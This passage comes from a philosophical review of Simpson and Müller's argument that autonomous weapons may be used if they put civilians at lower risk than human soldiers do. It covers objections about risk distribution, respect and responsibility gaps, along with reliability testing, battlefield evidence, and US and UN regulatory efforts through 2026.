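Simpson and Müller write as if the risk to every civilian fell from the same level, r1, to the same lower level, r2. A weapon could instead make most civilians safer and a few less safe. Simpson and Müller suggest that autonomous weapons could patrol areas held by Islamic State and attack only its pick-up trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back. Such a weapon might sometimes mistake a load of pipes for a gun.

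The figures in this example are hypothetical, and the example is not Simpson and Müller's. An area has 100,000 civilians, of whom 10,000 travel in pick-ups loaded with pipes or drilling equipment. With human soldiers, each civilian has a 10 in 10,000 chance of an unjust death, so the expected number of deaths is 100. With autonomous weapons, the risk falls to 2 in 10,000 for the 90,000 who do not travel in the pick-ups and rises to 30 in 10,000 for those who do. The expected number of deaths is now 18 in the first group and 30 in the second, or 48 in total. The average risk has fallen by more than half, but the risk to people in the pick-ups has tripled.

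This is policy F again. The weapon is better than human soldiers if r1 and r2 are averages, but the people in the trucks can reject it if the Precaution Thesis applies to each person. Simpson and Müller's reasoning requires the second interpretation, which may be very demanding. Almost any change of tactics makes someone less safe, if only by moving the fighting closer to their village, and rejecting this weapon would mean 52 more expected deaths. A less drastic remedy would be to keep the weapon away from the roads the trucks use.

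In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) identifies a related difficulty for contractualists. If nobody knows in advance who will be unlucky, each person's risk is the average, and the policy that is best for each is generally the one that does the least harm in total. Justifying a risk to each person then leads to the same result as adding up the harm. Fried thinks that letting people reject a policy that gives them an unusually high risk can be a real alternative to adding up the harm, but only in the limited range of cases where we know who those people are.

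If Fried is right, Simpson and Müller are closer to Arkin's appeal to total deaths than they suggest. Their comparison gives the same verdict as counting civilian deaths when civilians are equally exposed. But the people in the trucks still have an objection that a death total leaves out, and Simpson and Müller do not let soldiers' lives offset civilians'. A weapon that saved a hundred of an army's own soldiers and killed ten more enemy civilians would reduce total deaths but fail their test.

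Lenman's version of contractualism may also demand more than a low risk beforehand. Fried discusses an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town decides whether its ambulances may speed. Speeding would save five patients for every pedestrian it killed, and Kamm thinks the town may allow it. But the town may not commit its drivers to keep going when a pedestrian is in the way, even if five patients would die because the driver braked, since the policy is no longer in that pedestrian's interest. Lenman similarly holds that a policy has to be acceptable to everyone at all times.

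An army that launches a weapon it cannot recall has made something like this commitment. The cases differ because the ambulance driver can see the pedestrian, while often no one will know the weapon has selected the wrong target until it has fired. But if an operator could see the mistake in time, Lenman's principle suggests the army must keep a way of stopping the attack, even if doing so sometimes causes more deaths than it prevents.

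A civilian who had good reason to accept the lower risk may still be killed. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, denies that such a death is mere bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because even a justified killing infringes the victim's right not to be harmed and may leave others with a duty to compensate. The Precaution Thesis may not explain this duty. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who justify risks by people's prospects before anyone is harmed cannot show why the eventual victims should be compensated. Simpson and Müller would have to derive the duty from the infringement of the victim's right.

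### Whether a safer weapon can still be disrespectful

Some people object to any risk of being killed by a machine, however small. Simpson and Müller consider the possibility that people would prefer a higher risk of dying at human hands to a lower risk of being hunted by robots, just as some will pay more for a product to avoid paying tax on it. If this feeling were strong and widespread enough, it might justify a strict tolerance level, or giving up the weapons. They expect the feeling to fade as robots become common, just as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkout machines faded.

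The objection from respect is more serious, because if it succeeds, armies should not use autonomous weapons at all. In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that anything we intentionally do to people, even in war, must be directed at them as persons and express an attitude that they could recognise. Sparrow drew on this in 2007 to explain why someone must take responsibility for each killing. Simpson and Müller see a wider objection in Nagel's argument, that a machine cannot show its victims the respect that a human attacker can.

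Simpson and Müller reply that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. Nagel himself observed that our culture makes a punch in the mouth an insult and not only an injury. Artillery kills many people at a distance, and only someone nostalgic for medieval chivalry would now call it a disrespectful way to fight. They see no reason in principle why people should not come to regard robots the same way.

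This prediction about future attitudes does not show that using the weapons is respectful now. If convention determines what respect requires, and people today find the weapons degrading, then using them today is disrespectful. The reply also fits poorly with the Precaution Thesis, which requires reasons that each person at risk already has.

Sparrow developed the objection in 2016 by considering two views of the weapon. If the weapon is an agent that does the killing, no human decides whether the target lives or dies, and the relationship Nagel requires is missing. But if it is only a tool, the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. The officer does not know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

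Sparrow argues that sending the weapon may express contempt even if it is a tool. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows disrespect, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. He cites a survey that found the public strongly hostile to letting robots kill, and compares killing people by robot to treating them like vermin. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons weaker than their critics might like, but thinks the case is strong enough to support a treaty banning them.

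Sparrow also accepts much of the point about artillery. He writes that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to the weapons and the objection will lapse. He suspects that if it succeeds, people will grow more outraged at the idea of robots killing humans, because they will want to maintain a distinction between "us" and "them". Sparrow, Simpson and Müller therefore agree that attitudes could change, but Sparrow thinks present attitudes are a reason to act before that happens.

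Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, doubt that the weapons belong with poison gas and napalm, which are wrong because they cause gratuitous suffering. They propose instead that autonomous weapons are wrong because soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. Machines cannot understand this, so a commander cannot pass the permission to kill on to them. If they are right, combatants have a complaint that Simpson and Müller overlook, and r1 and r2 have no bearing on it. But the argument works only if the commander really passes the decision to the machine, because a commander who uses it as a tool still exercises the permission personally.

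The disagreement continued in a 2025 exchange. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller had objected that arguments of this kind would ban autonomous weapons even if the weapons led to fewer civilian deaths and less suffering. Schwarz and Renic replied that we cannot judge killing by its effectiveness alone. Unlike a machine, a soldier who fires on a position without knowing who is there still understands what it is to kill someone. They also called it an article of faith that the weapons will outperform humans morally, but their objection to machine killing would stand even if the weapons did.

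The objection is strongest when the weapon works as intended and kills an enemy soldier, because Nagel's principle concerns what we do to people intentionally. Simpson and Müller's test concerns civilians, whom the army does not intend to kill. If r2 is lower than r1, refusing to use the weapons out of respect for enemy soldiers would leave enemy civilians in greater danger.

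## Objections and attempts to apply the test, 2016 to 2026

Simpson and Müller's test is usable only if people can set a tolerance level for autonomous weapons and check whether a particular weapon meets it. Critics have raised doubts about both.

### Who sets the standard

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci made the most direct critique in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They agree that it can be acceptable for some deaths to leave no one to blame, but doubt that Simpson and Müller have found a fair way to decide which deaths those are. A learning system's behaviour may surprise everyone involved, and it depends on manufacturers, programmers and users, none of whom has exclusive control. Lawyers still disagree about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for such systems as we do for bridges, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that an argument that assumes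 such standards comes close to begging the question.

The 2015 paper does leave this work undone, but the objection does not refute its argument. Simpson and Müller claim only that an army may not use the weapons unless certain conditions hold. If no one can work out a standard for learning weapons, or tell whether a weapon meets it, an army has no grounds for saying that the conditions hold, so the argument would not permit anyone to use a weapon.

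The second objection, from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is that the phrase "as low as technologically feasible" encourages people to leave a moral question to engineers. Experts may honestly believe that they did everything anyone could expect of them, while a well-informed outsider would disagree. Courts judging medical negligence used to rely on the opinion of other doctors, but they have moved away from this, partly because professional opinion can be too conservative or reflect the profession's interests.

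Simpson and Müller answer this objection in their original paper. They say that the tolerance level is the reliability that morality requires and that public authorities must set it, while engineers only report what can be built. But outsiders will find those reports hard to check, because the companies that know whether a safer weapon is possible are often the ones that would have to develop it, and much of their work is secret. The public authorities also belong to the state that wants the weapon, while the people at risk live in another country and cannot vote in that state.

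Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's third objection is that other kinds of responsibility can be missing besides blame. Officials may be unable to explain to the public why a system acted as it did, and engineers may be unable to explain it even to each other. The people who build or use a system may also lack the awareness, skill or motivation to prevent harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in "active responsibility". For example, soldiers may know they must use a new weapon lawfully but have too little training to do so, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors.

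Simpson and Müller's division of duties partly addresses this, since a commander who uses a weapon outside its approved conditions is to blame. But it does not ensure that the commander is trained to recognise those conditions. Simpson and Müller's second condition requires engineers to build the safest weapon that current technology allows, but does not require anyone to improve the technology, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want engineers to look for solutions beyond the current state of the art.

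In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) denies that there is a moral gap to tolerate. Miller argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. Like the views of Himmelreich and Kiener, Miller's argument shows that someone must answer for the deaths, but not that anyone deserves blame.

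### What Müller has said since

Neither Simpson nor Müller seems to have replied to the 2021 critique in print. Müller's overview *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* dates from April 2020 and so predates the critique. A student thesis at Utrecht University, *Robots, Bridges, and Responsibility*, defends Simpson and Müller and concludes that the additional gaps do not disprove their theory.

Müller's views have become more cautious. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), he argued that the weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable, because a machine can record everything it does, whereas investigators often cannot establish what soldiers did. But he would rule out any system that left no one responsible "systematically or even just frequently", a limit that is not one of the two conditions. This limit can only refer to the number of deaths for which no one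 is responsible, because if everyone involved does their duty, every wrongful killing by the weapon leaves no one to blame, however few there are.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised in early 2026, Müller accepts that autonomous weapons might make it harder to identify and prosecute those responsible, although he thinks digital records leave this unclear. He still suggests that the real issue may be how to distribute risk. Following the risk theorist Sven Ove Hansson, he proposes asking who is exposed to the risk, who may benefit from it and who makes the decisions. The last question is close to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry about engineers, but he does not pursue it for weapons in the entry.

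### Why reliability is not one number

A public authority that is willing to set the standard must still decide what to measure. Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that no weapon has a single degree of reliability. A rifle jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the rifle may get better results in the desert than a novice does in a laboratory. Wood would therefore ask only whether a weapon is reliable for a particular user performing a particular task.

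For autonomous weapons, the mix of people in the area matters as much as the weather. In an invented example, a weapon correctly identifies 90% of combatants and mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a combatant. In a desert area with 100 combatants and 100 civilians, it would attack 90 combatants and, on average, 0.1 civilians. In a town with 100 combatants and 9,900 civilians, it would attack 90 combatants and about ten civilians. The weapon distinguishes combatants from civilians equally well in both places, but if the tolerance level is one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, as in Simpson and Müller's example, it easily meets the standard in the desert and fails it badly in the town.

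Wood also denies that we can directly compare a machine's reliability with a human's. An autonomous weapon needs people to maintain it, arm it, fix its software and decide where to send it, and their competence affects how well it works. The proper comparison is therefore between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. This is a problem for the popular version of the argument, which compares error rates, but it largely supports Simpson and Müller's comparison of whole forces. It does mean that a regulator would have to approve a weapon for particular places, tasks and crews, rather than once and for all.

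In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Maciej Zając opposes a ban but thinks that defenders of the weapons must show that each model can comply with the laws of war, through tests that realistically reproduce the conditions of its use. He suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail these tests, and that for a time all of them may. Manufacturers and armed forces may then press for easier tests, and he thinks ethicists should resist that pressure.

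Zając puts the burden of proof on supporters of a ban when they rely on other arguments, such as those from dignity or the danger of more frequent wars. They are asking states like Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea to give up a weapon that might protect their citizens, so he thinks they need reasons as weighty and as widely accepted as national defence. Supporters of a ban could reply that enemy civilians also have a right to security, and that a state should have to show that a new danger is acceptable before exposing them to it. Simpson and Müller's conditions also suggest that the burden falls on the state.

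Zając's best example of a lawful autonomous weapon is an uncrewed fighter that attacks only aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Everyone in an enemy aircraft there is a combatant, and aircrews can surrender only by bailing out. Simpson and Müller's first condition requires the weapon's risk to civilians (r2) to be lower than the risk from human pilots (r1). If human pilots in the zone pose no risk to civilians, r1 is zero and r2 cannot be lower. Read literally, the condition therefore rules out the weapon even where it cannot harm civilians. It would be more sensible to require that r2 be no higher than r1.

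### How much testing would be enough

Outside such zones, someone has to estimate the error rate. If each trial is independent and conditions stay the same, a weapon that errs with probability *p* in each trial has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* trials without an error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers must run enough error-free trials to bring this probability down to 5%.

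| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

If the weapon makes one mistake during testing, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100. To get the same assurance for each of ten combinations of terrain, task and crew, they need ten sets of trials. These numbers are manageable in a simulator, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is. Realistic field trials, with people playing frightened civilians, would be slow and expensive.

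A new version of the software may behave differently, so testers may have to start again. A weapon that learns during use may always behave differently from the version they tested. Miller points out that designers could reduce this problem by preventing the weapon from learning during a mission.

The enemy may adapt to the weapon in ways that are hard to control. Soldiers who discover that it ignores ambulances may start moving guns in ambulances. If it attacks trucks that carry heavy guns, they may fit pipes to civilian trucks to make it waste ammunition. Either tactic would make conditions differ from those in the trials, so 3,000 error-free trials from before the war would no longer show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

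Even if a weapon passed the tests, the army would also need an equally good estimate of how often its soldiers make mistakes in the same conditions, so that it could compare the two.

### The evidence on soldiers and machines

The best evidence on soldiers concerns American air strikes. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan obtained the military's assessments of reports that its strikes had harmed civilians, and visited many of the sites. The military attributed only 4% of cases to misidentification. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and these accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

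The gap between these figures is a reason not to let an army estimate r1 from its own records. But neither figure is an estimate of r1, because both concern why strikes that harmed civilians went wrong, not how likely a civilian in the area was to be killed unjustly. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how many civilians were exposed, how many died and which deaths were unjust, including killings by ground troops. No one has published such an estimate for a whole force.

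There is even less evidence for r2, because there is no public measurement of how often weapons that choose their own targets kill civilians in combat. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight raised the rate of successful strikes from between 10% and 20% to about 70% or 80%. In most of these attacks a pilot had already picked the target, so the drones were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The figures measure how often drones hit the chosen target and don't show how often that choice was wrong.

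In 2016 Müller expected autonomous weapons to reduce civilian deaths, for reasons much like Arkin's, but he had no combat data either. He thought machines could already recognise tanks and submarines fairly well, but that telling individual combatants from civilians would remain very difficult for some time.

The deadliest recent case involving AI does not provide the evidence needed to apply the test. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites reports, sourced to American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that suggests targets to people. Palantir says there is no evidence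 that its software was at fault.

Minab is therefore evidence about human targeting with the help of AI, and not directly about r2. If anything, it belongs in the baseline, because if armies that rely on such software kill more civilians, r1 rises and an autonomous weapon has a lower standard to meet. But an autonomous weapon working from the same outdated intelligence might have attacked the same school, with no one able to heed a warning.

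The one prominent refusal to supply autonomous weapons in 2026 rested partly on reliability. The AI company Anthropic would not let the US military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for this and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also objected that the necessary oversight did not exist, but accepted that such weapons might eventually be vital to national defence.

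This resembles the tolerance-level argument in that better technology could overcome the objection. But Amodei did not say how reliable the systems would have to be, or compare them with soldiers. Whether a machine met his standard would therefore not show whether it was more or less dangerous to enemy civilians than the troops it replaced.

### "Regulate, don't ban"

Simpson and Müller had argued for their practical conclusion, that autonomous weapons should be regulated rather than banned, before the 2015 paper appeared. They did so in *Killer Robots: Regulate, Don't Ban* (2014), a four-page policy memo for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. In Müller's later summary, the proposals included binding technical standards for how reliably the weapons distinguish combatants from civilians and keep harm proportionate. Making or distributing a weapon that fell short would be a war crime.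 A soldier who used a weapon in a situation it was not licensed for would be responsible for any resulting crime. Armies would have to keep a clear chain of command and collect data on what the weapons did. States would enforce these rules through their own law and internationally.

The proposals match the division of duties in the 2015 paper, but Müller's summary leaves out the comparison with an all-human force. A weapon could meet a technical standard for distinguishing targets and still raise the risk to civilians, for example if the army used it far more often.

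The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. The 2023 version calls for realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts, and for further testing when changes to the system could affect how it behaves. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

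The directive is close to the argument's requirements in some respects. It aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, which resembles the condition that r2 be as low as possible. Its rule on adaptive enemies addresses one of the weaknesses of testing. But it sets no maximum error rate and does not require the department to show that enemy civilians would be safer than with human soldiers. The department that wants the weapon also decides whether it is good enough. The directive allows a waiver for urgent need, but Simpson and Müller's argument does not, because an army's urgency gives the civilians no reason of their own to accept a higher risk.

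International rules would have to come mainly from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair developed a draft from 2024, and the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's work grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

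Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the group's final report for not reflecting all the progress states had made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

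The convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. At about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the proposal no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions". States now have two years to develop an instrument whose content and legal force are undecided.

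This falls well short of the binding international standards that Simpson and Müller called for in 2014. Müller writes in his encyclopedia entry that a total ban "now seems off the cards", but the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva opposed regulation as well as a ban. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a standard. Until the members agree on one, each state that builds the weapons will decide for itself how much risk the weapons may impose on another country's civilians.
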